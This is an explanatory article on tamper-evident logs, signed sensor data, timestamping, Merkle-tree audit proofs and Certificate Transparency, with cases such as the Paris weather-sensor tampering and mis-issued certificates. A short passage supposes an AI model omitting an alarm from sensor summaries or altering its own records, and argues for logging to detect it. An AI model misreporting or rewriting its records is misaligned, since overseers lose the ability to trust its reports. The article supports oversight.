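# Tamper-evident logs and signed sensor data as records that cannot be silently rewritten

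## What a signed or logged record can and cannot show

A tamper-evident record is data stored so that a reader can detect any later change to it. Such records matter when people must rely on a measurement or log made by someone they may have no reason to trust. Examples include public logs of website certificates, data from the seismic stations that monitor the nuclear test ban, images from some press cameras, recordings of lorry drivers' hours and, more recently, logs of what AI agents do. These systems share a small set of cryptographic tools, most of which date from the 1970s to the early 1990s.

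"Tamper-evident" is a weaker claim than "tamper-proof". People can still alter or destroy a tamper-evident record, but not without leaving signs. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, gave the laboratory notebook as an example on paper. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, the entries follow one another with no page left blank, and a notary or a manager may sign it at intervals. A digital file has no such binding, and an edit need not leave any mark on the disk. Some vendors sell "write once, read many" storage that is meant to forbid edits altogether. Oprea and Bowers, in *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage*, point out that most of these products enforce the rule in software on ordinary hard disks, so an insider with full access can get round it. Their own design is meant to detect changes made after archiving, not to prevent them.

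### Five questions about a temperature reading

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the automatic weather station at Paris-Charles de Gaulle airport recorded a rise from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, according to *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world outcomes, used this station alone to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the maximum would not be 18 °C. The station had recorded a similar jump on 6 April. Météo-France, the national forecasting office, inspected the equipment and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police.

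Someone who receives "21.9" as a line in a file can ask five things about it:

- **Change.** Is this the number the station recorded, or has somebody edited it since?
- **Origin.** Did it come from that station, running its proper software?
- **Time.** Did the record exist on the evening of 15 April?
- **Completeness.** Are these all the readings, or has somebody left some out?
- **Truth.** Was the air at the airport really at 21.9 °C?

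Cryptography can show a record's origin and time, and whether it has been changed, provided that certain keys stay secret or certain hashes stay public. It can show whether any readings are missing only if they carry counters or go into an append-only log, where an operator can add entries but nobody can change or remove one undetected. It cannot show whether the readings are true.

### Change: hashes and hash chains

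A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any bit of the data changes. A hash function h takes a string of bits of any length and outputs a string of fixed length l. It must be easy to compute, and it must be infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of different inputs x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). SHA-256, a common hash function, outputs 32 bytes whether the input is one temperature reading or a year of them.

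Suppose Météo-France hashes its April readings and sends the 32-byte hash to an auditor. If the auditor later receives the full file, she can hash it again and compare the two hashes. If anyone has changed 21.9 to 16.9 in the meantime, the hashes will differ. She doesn't need to keep a copy of the data, and she can't work out the contents of a large file from its hash. But anyone could recover a single temperature from its hash by hashing every plausible value and looking for the match, so a well-designed system adds random digits before hashing. The method fails if the person who edits the file can also replace the stored hash, so someone else must hold the hash.

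A hash chain extends this protection to a sequence. The station hashes its first reading, then hashes each later reading together with the previous hash. A station that takes a reading every minute produces 1,440 a day, and the last hash in the chain fixes all of them and their order. But an operator who controls the whole chain can alter an early reading and recompute every hash after it, and the new chain will be internally consistent. An auditor cannot detect the recalculation unless someone outside has kept an earlier hash. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* makes the same point about a logging system that joins its hashes in a tree instead of a line.

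### Origin: signatures, certificates and attestation

A digital signature is a value made with a private key that lets anyone with the matching public key check who signed the data and whether it has been altered. If the station signs the line "Charles de Gaulle, 15 April, 21.9", an insurer in another country can check it without contacting anyone. The check shows only that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. A thief who copies the key out of the station can sign any data, so designers of signing devices try to keep the key inside a chip that never releases it.

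The insurer also has to know that the public key belongs to the station. For this she needs a certificate, which is itself a signed statement. Météo-France might sign one saying that the key belongs to the Charles de Gaulle station from January 2026 to December 2027. The issuer can later revoke the certificate, declaring that others should no longer accept signatures made with the key. Because certificates expire and can be revoked, it matters when a signature was made. Haber and Stornetta argue in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that a person checking a signature has to establish that the signer made it while the certificate was valid, and that the easiest way is to attach an independent timestamp to the document and signature together. Without a timestamp, a thief who steals the key in June can sign a reading and date it April.

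Attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, of which device and software produced some data. When the station starts up, a protected chip could hash the program about to run and sign that hash with a key installed at the factory. The recipient compares the hash with the one the manufacturer published for the approved version. A match rules out a substituted program, but the approved program may still have a fault, and the chip cannot detect nearby objects that affect the thermometer's reading.

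### Time: linked timestamps and the newspaper

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by a third party that given data existed at a given time. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the research company Bellcore, began their 1991 paper with the crudest version, a "digital safety-deposit box". The client sends the whole document to a service, which records the date and keeps a copy. This exposes the document to eavesdroppers and to the service, takes up storage, and fails if the service loses or corrupts its copy. To avoid these problems, the client can send only a hash, and the service can add the time, sign the result and return it, keeping nothing. A dishonest service can still sign a false date.

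Haber and Stornetta proposed to tie the service's hands by linking each certificate to the one before. When the n-th request arrives, with hash yₙ from client idₙ, the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here tₙ is the time and Lₙ is the link, which contains the previous request and a hash of the previous link. The service also tells each client who came next. The service cannot back-date a document, because the certificates issued just after the chosen time would have to contain bits of that document, and other clients already hold those certificates. It cannot date a document ahead either, because the certificate would need bits from requests that have not yet come in. A sceptic can check a date by asking the next client for her certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The only fraud left is to invent a chain of false certificates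 longer than the sceptic is willing to check. These limits on dates do not depend on the signatures, so they hold even if the service's key leaks, but they require clients to keep their certificates.

The paper's other scheme has no central service. The client feeds the document's hash into a pseudorandom generator, which picks k other users, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. A forger has to find a hash that selects only his accomplices. If a fraction ε of all users is corrupt, he must try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes on average. With one corrupt user in ten and k = 20, that is 10²⁰ attempts. Even with nine corrupt users in ten, about 440 signatures give the same protection. However, the scheme requires many users to be reachable and willing to sign on demand.

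Linking was the method that reached the market, with a newspaper in place of the telephone calls. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) merges many requests into a tree of hashes with a single value at the top, and suggests printing that value in newspaper advertisements, which would end up on microfilm in many libraries. Surety, a company spun out of Bellcore, began doing this in 1995. In *Genesis of Blockchain*, a transcribed conversation, Haber recalls a small classified advertisement in the national edition of the Sunday *New York Times*, carrying a hash that depends on every request the company has ever received. Surety's *Our Technology* describes the notice as weekly and claims that it stops everyone, including the company, from back-dating a stamp. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a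 digital document* (2020) points out that customers must still trust the service to turn nobody away and the newspaper to print the same number for every reader. The second is easy to believe of a printed newspaper, whereas a web server can send each visitor a different page. By itself, a weekly notice shows only that a document existed before a certain Sunday, so anyone who wants the hour has to rely on finer records.

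A timestamp shows that data existed by a certain time, but not how long it had existed before then. Haber and Stornetta therefore treated a stamp, in general, as evidence only against back-dating, and Oprea and Bowers add that a user can stamp an old document again and present the later date. To show that a record is no older than its stated date, its maker has to include something that nobody could have known earlier, as a kidnapper does by photographing a hostage with the day's newspaper. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone switch that has to take linking data from the previous call before it can process the next, which fixes each call's place between its neighbours. A weather station would get similar limits on both the earliest and latest possible time of a reading if it chained its readings as it took them and included a recently published hash from outside.

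If someone finds a way to produce collisions in a hash function, every timestamp that relied on it comes into doubt, including those issued years before. The remedy is to timestamp the record again with a stronger function while the old one is still secure. The new timestamp has to cover the document and its original certificate together. The inventors' 1991 paper advised renewing the certificate alone, which Bayer and colleagues corrected a year later, because a forger who can produce collisions could then attach the renewed certificate to a different document. Timestamping a signed document before the signing key leaks also keeps the signature credible, since a signature that provably existed before the leak must have come from the key's owner.

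### Completeness: counters and logs

A valid signature on one reading doesn't show whether another reading was deleted. The simplest way to help detect deletions is to include a counter in the signed data. If reading 4,814 directly follows reading 4,812, one is missing. Haber and Stornetta suggested a similar method for offices, in which a company hashes each document it creates, enters the hash in a daily log and has the log timestamped each evening. An investigator can then tell whether a document has been changed or is missing.

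Both methods can miss the removal of the most recent readings, because it leaves no gap in the numbers. To detect it, the recipient needs to know how many readings to expect, or by when. An event that never entered the log leaves no gap either. Oprea and Bowers acknowledge this limit in their archive design, which assumes that every document reaches the company's logging server before anything else happens to it. After that, the server indexes each document by hash and regularly lodges a short summary with an outside party. It can then prove that a given document was in the archive by a given date, or that it was not yet there, which guards against someone giving an old document a new timestamp.

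### Truth, and what exposed the Paris readings

The meteorologist Ruben Hallali thinks someone most likely held a heating device near the sensor at Charles de Gaulle, as Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports. If he is right, the thermometer measured the warm air correctly, and the 21.9 °C reading would have passed every check even if the station had used all these tools, with its software attested and each reading numbered, signed, chained and timestamped within seconds. The false input would have entered at capture, when a sensor turns an event into data, and the later steps would have preserved it. The tools can show integrity, meaning that a record is the same as it was at capture, but not truth, meaning that what the sensor captured matched the world. A signed falsehood may well do more harm than an unsigned one because people are readier to act on it.

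The cause is still only suspected. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) traces the popular story about a battery-powered hairdryer to speculation on the forum of Infoclimat, a French climate association. *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator ANJ, states that Paris prosecutors opened a criminal investigation on 4 May. In July, it said only that the sensors may have been hacked.

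The grounds for suspicion all came from outside the temperature reading. Humidity at the station plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose. Ta Nea notes that no neighbouring station recorded a matching change. Betting volume on the two days was more than double the usual level. Météo-France also cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). Most of this evidence consists of other records, and it was available only because someone had kept them in detail. If the station had stored only the daily maximum, it would have left one unremarkable figure for a spring day. So although cryptography cannot establish whether a reading is true, protecting raw data at full resolution gives people evidence they can use to argue about it. Polymarket responded by moving its Paris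 contracts to the airport at Le Bourget, so they still depended on a single source.

### Custody, and reports written by machines

Records often pass through human hands before anyone hashes them. Chain of custody is the documented sequence of who held a record, when, and what they did to it. Suppose a technician takes a memory card out of the station on 16 April and the police hash its contents on the 20th. The hash can reveal any change made after that. For the four days before, a court would want to know who had the card, whether it was in a sealed bag, and who opened the bag. A custody record lists people a lawyer can question. It is weaker evidence than a hash, since people lie and forget, but it covers things the hash does not, including the link between the card and the station. Hashing the data at the moment of capture shortens the period for which anyone has to rely on a technician's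 word.

There is more reason to keep such records when an AI system writes the reports or runs the equipment. If a model summarizes a factory's sensor data for managers every night and leaves out an alarm, by mistake or otherwise, a manager who has only the summary will not find out. An engineer can check the summary against the data months later if the sensors' output was signed with keys the model cannot use and put in an append-only log before the model read it. It helps to log everything routinely. Haber and Stornetta observed that when a company time-stamps all its documents on creation, it is too late to alter the incriminating ones by the time anyone knows which they are. The same argument applies to a machine that might alter its own record. But a system that also decides when to take a reading or where to point the camera can still shape what enters the log.

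## How an append-only log proves that its past has not been rewritten

Checking that a record belongs to a hash chain is slow, because the checker has to recompute every link from that record to the latest hash. An append-only log arranges its hashes in a tree instead, so a checker needs only a few dozen of them even when the log has tens of millions of entries. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta had already used a tree to combine a batch of timestamp requests into one value. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) showed how to keep adding entries to a single tree, called a history tree, and still prove at any time that the current tree contains an earlier version. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013; RFC 6962), the specification for public logs of website certificates, uses essentially the same tree, and the worked example below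 follows that version.

### Clients, operator and auditors

In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients create and submit events, an operator that nobody has to trust stores them in the log, and auditors check the operator. The operator gives each new event the next number and computes one hash that depends on every event so far. It then signs the hash together with the number and returns this signed hash, called the tree head, to the client.

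The design assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find a collision in the hash function, and that at least one auditor is honest. It also assumes that clients follow the rules while they submit an event and immediately pass the tree head they get back to the auditors. After that, a client, like the operator, can be dishonest. Sending the tree head immediately protects the log against clients who later change their minds. A manager who regrets an instruction she put on record might persuade the operator to drop it, but by then an auditor has a tree head that covers it.

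Clients can also submit false events. Crosby and Wallach said in their conference talk that the system cannot keep "junk" out of the log, which is the same problem as the heated thermometer.

### Building a tree of seven entries

Suppose a weather station logs seven temperature readings. RFC 6962 has two rules for hashing them, where || means "followed by":

- the hash of an entry is SHA-256(0x00 || entry);
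- the hash of a node is SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash).

The different first bytes distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, an operator could present the two hashes beneath a node as a log entry, because the resulting hash would be the same either way.

Below, H(x, y) stands for the node above x and y. The letters come from the RFC's example, which is why the seventh entry's hash is labeled j.

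| Entries | New permanent hashes | Tree head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | b, g = H(a, b) | g |
| 3 | c | H(g, c) |
| 4 | d, h = H(c, d), k = H(g, h) | k |
| 5 | e | H(k, e) |
| 6 | f, i = H(e, f) | H(k, i) |
| 7 | j | H(k, l), where l = H(i, j) |

At seven entries the tree looks like this:

```
              tree head
             /         \
            k           l
          /   \        / \
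         g     h      i   j
        / \   / \    / \  |
       a   b c   d  e   f |
       |   | |   |  |   | |
       1   2 3   4  5   6 7
```

Once a node has a full set of entries beneath it, its hash never changes. The hash g has covered entries 1 and 2 since the log had two entries, and k will cover the first four for as long as the log exists. The hash l is still temporary, because an eighth entry will pair with the seventh and change every hash above them. Old and new tree heads therefore share permanent hashes, which the proofs use.

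### Proving that an entry is in the log

An insurer has the signed tree head for size 7 and a copy of entry 4, and she wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, c, g and l. She then works her way up the tree:

1. She hashes entry 4, which gives d.
2. She computes h = H(c, d).
3. She computes k = H(g, h).
4. She computes H(k, l) and compares it with the signed tree head.

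If the two match, entry 4 is in the log, in fourth place. To pass off a different reading, the operator would have to find a collision, meaning other data that lead to the same tree head. The insurer doesn't need to see any of the other six readings.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An auditor kept the tree head from the time when the log had three entries, T₃ = H(g, c). She now receives T₇, the tree head for seven entries, and wants to know whether the first three are still the same. She has none of the entries herself. The operator sends a consistency proof made up of c, d, g and l, from which she recomputes both tree heads:

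1. She computes H(g, c), which must equal T₃.
2. She computes h = H(c, d), then k = H(g, h), then H(k, l), which must equal T₇.

The auditor uses the hashes g and c in both calculations. Because nobody can find a collision, a match with T₃ means that the operator used these hashes when he signed T₃, and a match with T₇ means that they sit in the same places under the new tree head. Together they cover entries 1, 2 and 3, so those entries have not changed. The hashes d and l cover only the entries added later. The auditor can now discard T₃ and keep T₇ for the next check.

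Some consistency proofs are even shorter. When the log grows from size 4 to size 7, the operator needs to send only l, because the old tree head is k itself. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, according to Laurie and colleagues.

### Changing an old entry

Suppose the operator changes entry 2 from 21.9 to 16.9. The hash b becomes b′, so g becomes g′, k becomes k′, and T₇, the tree head for size 7, becomes T₇′. But he has already signed and sent out T₃ and T₇.

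He could leave T₇ in place and hand out the altered reading. Anyone who asks for an inclusion proof of entry 2 will get a, h and l, hash the altered reading, and arrive at T₇′, which doesn't match the signed T₇, so the inclusion check fails.

Or he could sign T₇′ and present it as the real tree head. Every inclusion proof against T₇′ will then work, including the one for the altered reading. A newcomer who has never seen an earlier tree head will find nothing wrong, but the auditor who kept T₃ will detect the change. If the operator sends her the original g, her first calculation gives T₃, but her second gives T₇ instead of T₇′. If he sends g′, her second calculation gives T₇′, but her first no longer gives T₃. No value of g satisfies both, so the consistency check fails.

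The failed check shows that the two tree heads do not match on the first three entries, but not which entry has changed or what it was before. She needs an old copy of the data to find that out. The operator may also decline to send a proof, perhaps blaming a technical fault. If a log cannot supply an inclusion proof for an entry its operator has promised to include, Laurie and colleagues count that as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

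### What the proofs cost

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on the system logs of their department at Rice University. They collected four million events from 13 servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log was about 3 KB. With a hash chain, the same proof would need 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB at 20 bytes each.

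Inclusion proofs stay short because each level of the tree halves the number of candidates. A tree of 80 million entries has 27 levels above its entries, since 80 million lies between 2²⁶ (about 67 million) and 2²⁷ (about 134 million). A bare inclusion proof with SHA-256 therefore needs at most 27 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 864 bytes in total. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by 32 bytes.

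The prototype's proofs were more than three times as long as that, averaging 3,100 bytes, even though it used SHA-1, an older function with hashes of only 20 bytes. They were longer partly because each hash came with another 20 bytes of labels for searching, and partly because each proof traced two paths to the top of the tree, one from the requested event and one from the newest. A proof could therefore contain up to 54 nodes of 40 bytes each, or 2,160 bytes. The paper does not itemize the rest, but it presumably includes the event itself (about 175 bytes on average) and the formatting. Compression halved the proofs, which suggests that much of their bulk was labels and formatting, because hashes hardly compress.

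The labels let an auditor check that search results are complete. Suppose a bank labels each transaction with its value, and each node with the largest value beneath it. An auditor who asks for every transaction over $10,000 can skip any branch whose label is lower. The hashes cover the labels, so the operator cannot lower a label to hide a payment without detection. The same method lets the operator delete transactions under agreed rules, such as all those below $100 after a year. The operator keeps the hash and label at the top of each deleted branch, which proves that nothing in it was large enough to keep. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted all events except those from a single server, which removed 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes. Auditors have to finish any checks that depend on the deleted parts before deletion, because the operator cannot produce those proofs afterwards.

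On one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor, the prototype added 1,750 events per second. Signing the tree heads took 83% of the processing time, and moving this work to other processors would raise the rate to an estimated 10,500 events per second. Alternatively, the operator could sign only one tree head in 16, with several clients sharing each signature, for an estimated 17,000. The department's servers produced only about ten events per second, so even the slowest arrangement was fast enough. Storage was a bigger burden, as the tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the 14 GB of logs. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events held in memory, but only 32 per second for older events scattered across the disk.

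These figures are from 2009, and the prototype's cryptography was modest even then. The conference slides recommended longer hashes, which were 33% slower to compute, and a newer kind of signature that was 66% faster. The log's structure has lasted better. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, builds this kind of logging into website certificates themselves.

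### Forward integrity: a key that the machine erases

The history tree is designed for an operator who may be dishonest from the start. An older approach is designed for an honest machine that somebody may break into later. It aims for forward integrity, meaning that nobody can alter entries written before the break-in without being noticed. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this goal for audit logs, in work from the late 1990s that led to Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

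Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave a practical version. The logging machine and a trusted server, which are in contact only now and then, start with a shared secret key A₀. For entry number j, the machine does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain, giving the chain value Yⱼ.
2. It computes Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a checksum that only someone with the key can produce.
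3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

An attacker who takes over the machine after entry 5,000 finds the key A₅₀₀₁. He cannot reverse the hash function to get A₅₀₀₀ or any earlier key, so he cannot read the old entries or forge replacements for them. The server still has A₀, so it can compute every key and check the whole log.

Entries written after the break-in have no such protection. The intruder has the current key and can compute all later ones, so he can make the machine log whatever he likes with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey accept this as a limit on any such scheme. A machine with a fast, reliable connection to the server could send each entry as it was written and would not need the scheme. Without such a connection, the designer has to weigh how often the machine reports against how often someone is likely to break in.

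The method also depends on the machine erasing its keys. An owner who secretly keeps a copy of A₀ can rewrite the log from the beginning. Forward integrity is therefore more useful to a company worried about intruders than to a regulator who distrusts the company.

### Cutting off the end

An intruder's most incriminating traces are usually the latest ones, such as the failed logins just before he got in. Suppose they are entries 4,961 to 5,000. He cannot rewrite them, but he can delete them, and the remaining 4,960 entries still form an unbroken chain with correct codes because each chain value covers only what came before it. Ma and Tsudik named this a truncation attack and found that both the Bellare and Yee scheme and the Schneier and Kelsey scheme were vulnerable to it.

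Schneier and Kelsey proposed a partial defence. When the machine closes a log, it writes a final record and erases the last key, so an intruder cannot forge that record at an earlier position. But a log still in use has no final record, and the server cannot determine how many entries it should have received from a computer that logs events as they happen.

Ma and Tsudik address this by merging the signatures of all entries into one. With each new entry, the machine adds a new signature to the combined one and erases the separate signature. An intruder finds only the combined signature for all 5,000 entries and cannot work backwards to the one for 4,960. In the basic version, however, checking one entry requires verifying the entire log, and a failed check does not show which entry caused the failure.

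In a history tree, an operator can truncate the log undetected only by removing entries that no outsider's tree head covers yet. An operator who has given out a tree head for 5,000 entries cannot later claim that there were only 4,960. This is another reason for clients to pass their tree heads on immediately.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can get past both kinds of proof by keeping two logs, which is called a split view. Suppose he signs T₃ and then splits the log in two. He shows the insurer a version in which the fourth reading is 21.9 and a betting website a version in which it is 16.9, and he signs a separate series of tree heads for each. The insurer can check that 21.9 is in her log and that her log extends T₃, and the website can do the same for 16.9. Neither finds anything wrong, because each version is a valid append-only log.

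The insurer and the website can discover it only by comparing tree heads. If they hold different tree heads for the same log size, the operator's two signatures prove his dishonesty to anyone. If the sizes differ, they can ask him for a consistency proof between the two heads, which he cannot give. He also cannot merge the two versions later, because any tree head that extends one contradicts the other, so he has to keep the two audiences apart for as long as the log runs.

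Crosby and Wallach suggest that clients and auditors share tree heads with each other, or that the operator publish each one where everyone will see the same value, as Surety does in its newspaper notice. Public logs now also use witnesses, independent parties that countersign tree heads. All of these methods need a channel that the operator does not control, because the proofs will not expose him if he is the only source of tree heads for everyone who relies on the log.

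### Why someone has to check

Crosby and Wallach argue that audits of a tamper-evident log have to be routine. Before the history tree, designers tended to treat them as rare, done when an investigator wanted to look up an old event. If the operator knows that nobody will compare a particular tree head with a later one, he can add a client's event, send her a signed tree head that covers it, and then return to the previous state and continue without her event. The signature on her tree head is valid and her inclusion proof works, but her event is missing from the log that everyone else sees.

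Every tree head therefore needs some chance of being audited, though not a certainty. If auditors pick 5% of tree heads at random, an operator who cheats once has a 95% chance of not being caught, but one who cheats 100 times has only about a 0.6% chance. The auditors can also divide the work. Crosby and Wallach imagine several organizations sharing a log, with each one auditing the tree heads that its own clients receive and occasionally exchanging some with the others. Accounting firms could likewise audit the log servers of their corporate customers.

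Regular auditing also makes short proofs worth having. Adding an entry to a hash chain takes less work than adding one to a tree, but the saving disappears at the next audit, when the chain's auditor has to go through every entry added since the previous audit. If nobody audits the logs, the operator can alter either kind undetected, and neither is then tamper-evident by Crosby and Wallach's definition.

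## Certificate Transparency in daily use, with its failures and costs

The public logs of website certificates have used this design for more than a decade. When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate that ties a public key to the bank's domain name. A certificate authority, which is a company or agency, signs the certificate and is supposed to check first that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of authorities, and most of these can issue one for any site, so a single careless authority puts every website at risk.

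In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and in July issued himself a certificate for google.com. Such a certificate lets someone who controls the network pose as Google and read the traffic. Nobody noticed until 28 August, when large-scale interception of users in Iran came to light, according to *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* by Dowling, Günther and colleagues. The breach led to hundreds of false certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), which credits it with prompting the move to public logs. At the time, Google had no list of the certificates issued in its name. It later proposed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities enter their certificates in public append-only logs. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the owner of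 the domain name can find it in the logs.

### From authority to log to browser

A certificate normally reaches the browser in four steps:

1. The authority prepares a draft, called a pre-certificate, and sends it to at least two logs.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period.
3. The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
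4. The browser checks the authority's signature and the SCTs, and refuses the connection if either is missing or invalid.

The fixed period is the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. It lets a log respond to certificate authorities immediately and update its tree later. But *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that several important logs have missed the deadline. Browser makers can stop trusting a log that misses it.

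An SCT is weaker than an inclusion proof because a dishonest log operator could sign one and never publish the certificate. The browser could ask the log for a proof, but the request would reveal to the operator which site the user was visiting. Chrome at first worked around this problem by requiring that one of the SCTs come from a log run by Google. It dropped that rule in April 2022, a year after it began auditing SCTs itself, according to Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy*.

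Firefox has required SCTs on desktop computers since version 135, as Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Chrome and Safari already required them. Under these rules, an authority could still issue a certificate without logging it, and software other than the main browsers might accept it. Chrome now also requires the authorities it trusts to log all their website certificates. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs* notes that its customers have been unable to opt out of logging since 1 June 2026.

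### Who stores, who checks and who reads

In Certificate Transparency, logs store the certificates, auditors and witnesses check that each log only grows, and monitors search the entries for certificates that should not have been issued.

Ristić (2025) notes in *Waiting for Static CT Logs* that only five organizations (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates in September 2025. He adds that, as a side effect of compulsory logging, certificate authorities, which used to issue certificates independently, now have to stop if too few logs are working.

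Most of the people who regularly audit logs work at Google. Chrome's automated checker tests each log's availability, its proofs and whether it includes the certificates its operator promised to add. Security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). A log must be available 99% of the time, and its contents must always be correct. The arrangement works, but Google does much of the auditing while also running logs of its own.

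Witnesses are the intended defence against a split view. A witness countersigns a new tree head only after checking a consistency proof from the last one it signed, and it does not examine the entries' contents. Progress has been slow. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small open-source devices, called ArmoredWitness, run by volunteers around the world. One Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all 15, so they do not yet amount to 15 independent witnesses. An earlier network, OmniWitness, covered software and firmware logs, and the published list includes no certificate logs.

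In spring 2026 Transparency.dev still listed Google's witnesses as staging versions, with a production version in preparation. The witness run by Geomys, a small software maintenance firm, was also a staging version, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs. Browsers check SCTs but not witness signatures on certificate logs, so for now the web relies on Chrome's auditors and on monitors comparing their downloads to expose a split view.

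Monitoring is the hardest job to staff, because usually only the owner of a domain name knows whether a certificate for it is genuine. Many owners rely on a service to read the logs for them. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare's service sends alerts for more than 650,000 domains, but that for years it sent one for every routine renewal, up to six a year for a single certificate. One customer turned the alerts off for all his sites and admitted he had already stopped reading them.

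Cloudflare now leaves certificates it ordered itself out of its alerts. When it creates a key for a customer's site, it stores a hash of the public key before anything reaches a log. If a new log entry contains the same key, Cloudflare sends no alert. It compares keys rather than certificates because the pre-certificate appears in the log before Cloudflare has received the final certificate, and the key is the same in both.

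### Found in three days, missed for eighteen months

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued certificates for two Google subdomains that Google had not requested. Google employees noticed them in the logs by 17 September, and the certificates were revoked immediately. Dowling and colleagues put the exposure at three days, compared with weeks for the DigiNotar certificates. Facebook's security team also used the logs to find two certificates that broke its internal rules, before anyone had used them.

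The second case went worse, although the affected company, Cloudflare, runs both logs and a monitoring service. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. This is the internet address of Cloudflare's public resolver, which millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. An attacker who had one of the private keys and could intercept the traffic might have read or altered those lookups. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems.

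All twelve certificates were in public logs. The first dates from 18 February 2024, but Cloudflare's staff did not start to investigate until 3 September 2025, two days after someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News. Cloudflare admits that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, that it had not filtered out enough routine alerts for staff to keep up, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because there were already so many alerts. It then misfiled two reports from outsiders. Three of the certificates had still not been revoked when Cloudflare finally contacted Fina.

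Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but says it could not have seen interception between a user and its servers. It also calls the discovery lucky. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not. Most programs that look up addresses do not check SCTs, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs, provided they trusted Fina. Chrome's new logging rule would not have helped, because it applies only to authorities that Chrome trusts.

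Dowling and colleagues had proved that the logs' cryptography is sound if the hash function and signatures are. They had also proved that a dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest log for breaking a promise. But their analysis explicitly excludes threats that arise when somebody fails to act. In the 1.1.1.1 case, the logs met all the proofs' requirements, but the evidence had no effect for 18 months.

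### How a small error can end a log

If a memory fault flips one bit of a certificate just before the log hashes it, the log signs a tree head that covers a certificate nobody submitted. It can then never keep its promise to include the real one. The operator cannot correct the entry, because that would change every later tree head, and an auditor could not distinguish the repair from tampering.

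IPng Networks, a small Swiss operator, lost part of a log in this way. Operators divide their logs into shards, each for certificates that expire within a given period, usually six months. IPng retired its Halloumi shard for the second half of 2026 after wrong data entered the tree at two entries. Each certificate carries SCTs from more than one log, so losing one shard need not stop any website from working.

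Valsorda explains in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that ordinary backups don't protect a log, because restoring one would return the log to an earlier state, without certificates that its operator has already promised to include. He advises operators to save each entry safely to disk before they sign anything, and to use error-correcting memory.

Chrome can also reject a log for being offline too often. In March 2026, Suvorov noticed that Cloudflare's newest logs all seemed to be listed as rejected (*Static CT Logs*, 2026). Luke Valenta of Cloudflare replied that Chrome had rejected them because of intermittent outages, which Cloudflare had not yet explained, and that the company would apply again with new logs.

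### What a log costs to run

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority that issues most of the world's public certificates, used to run logs of the original 2013 design. The logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services, according to Aas. Each shard held 7 to 10 terabytes in a relational database, and a test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors repeatedly overloaded the servers by trying to download whole logs. When Let's Encrypt slowed the downloads to prevent this, monitors took longer to find false certificates.

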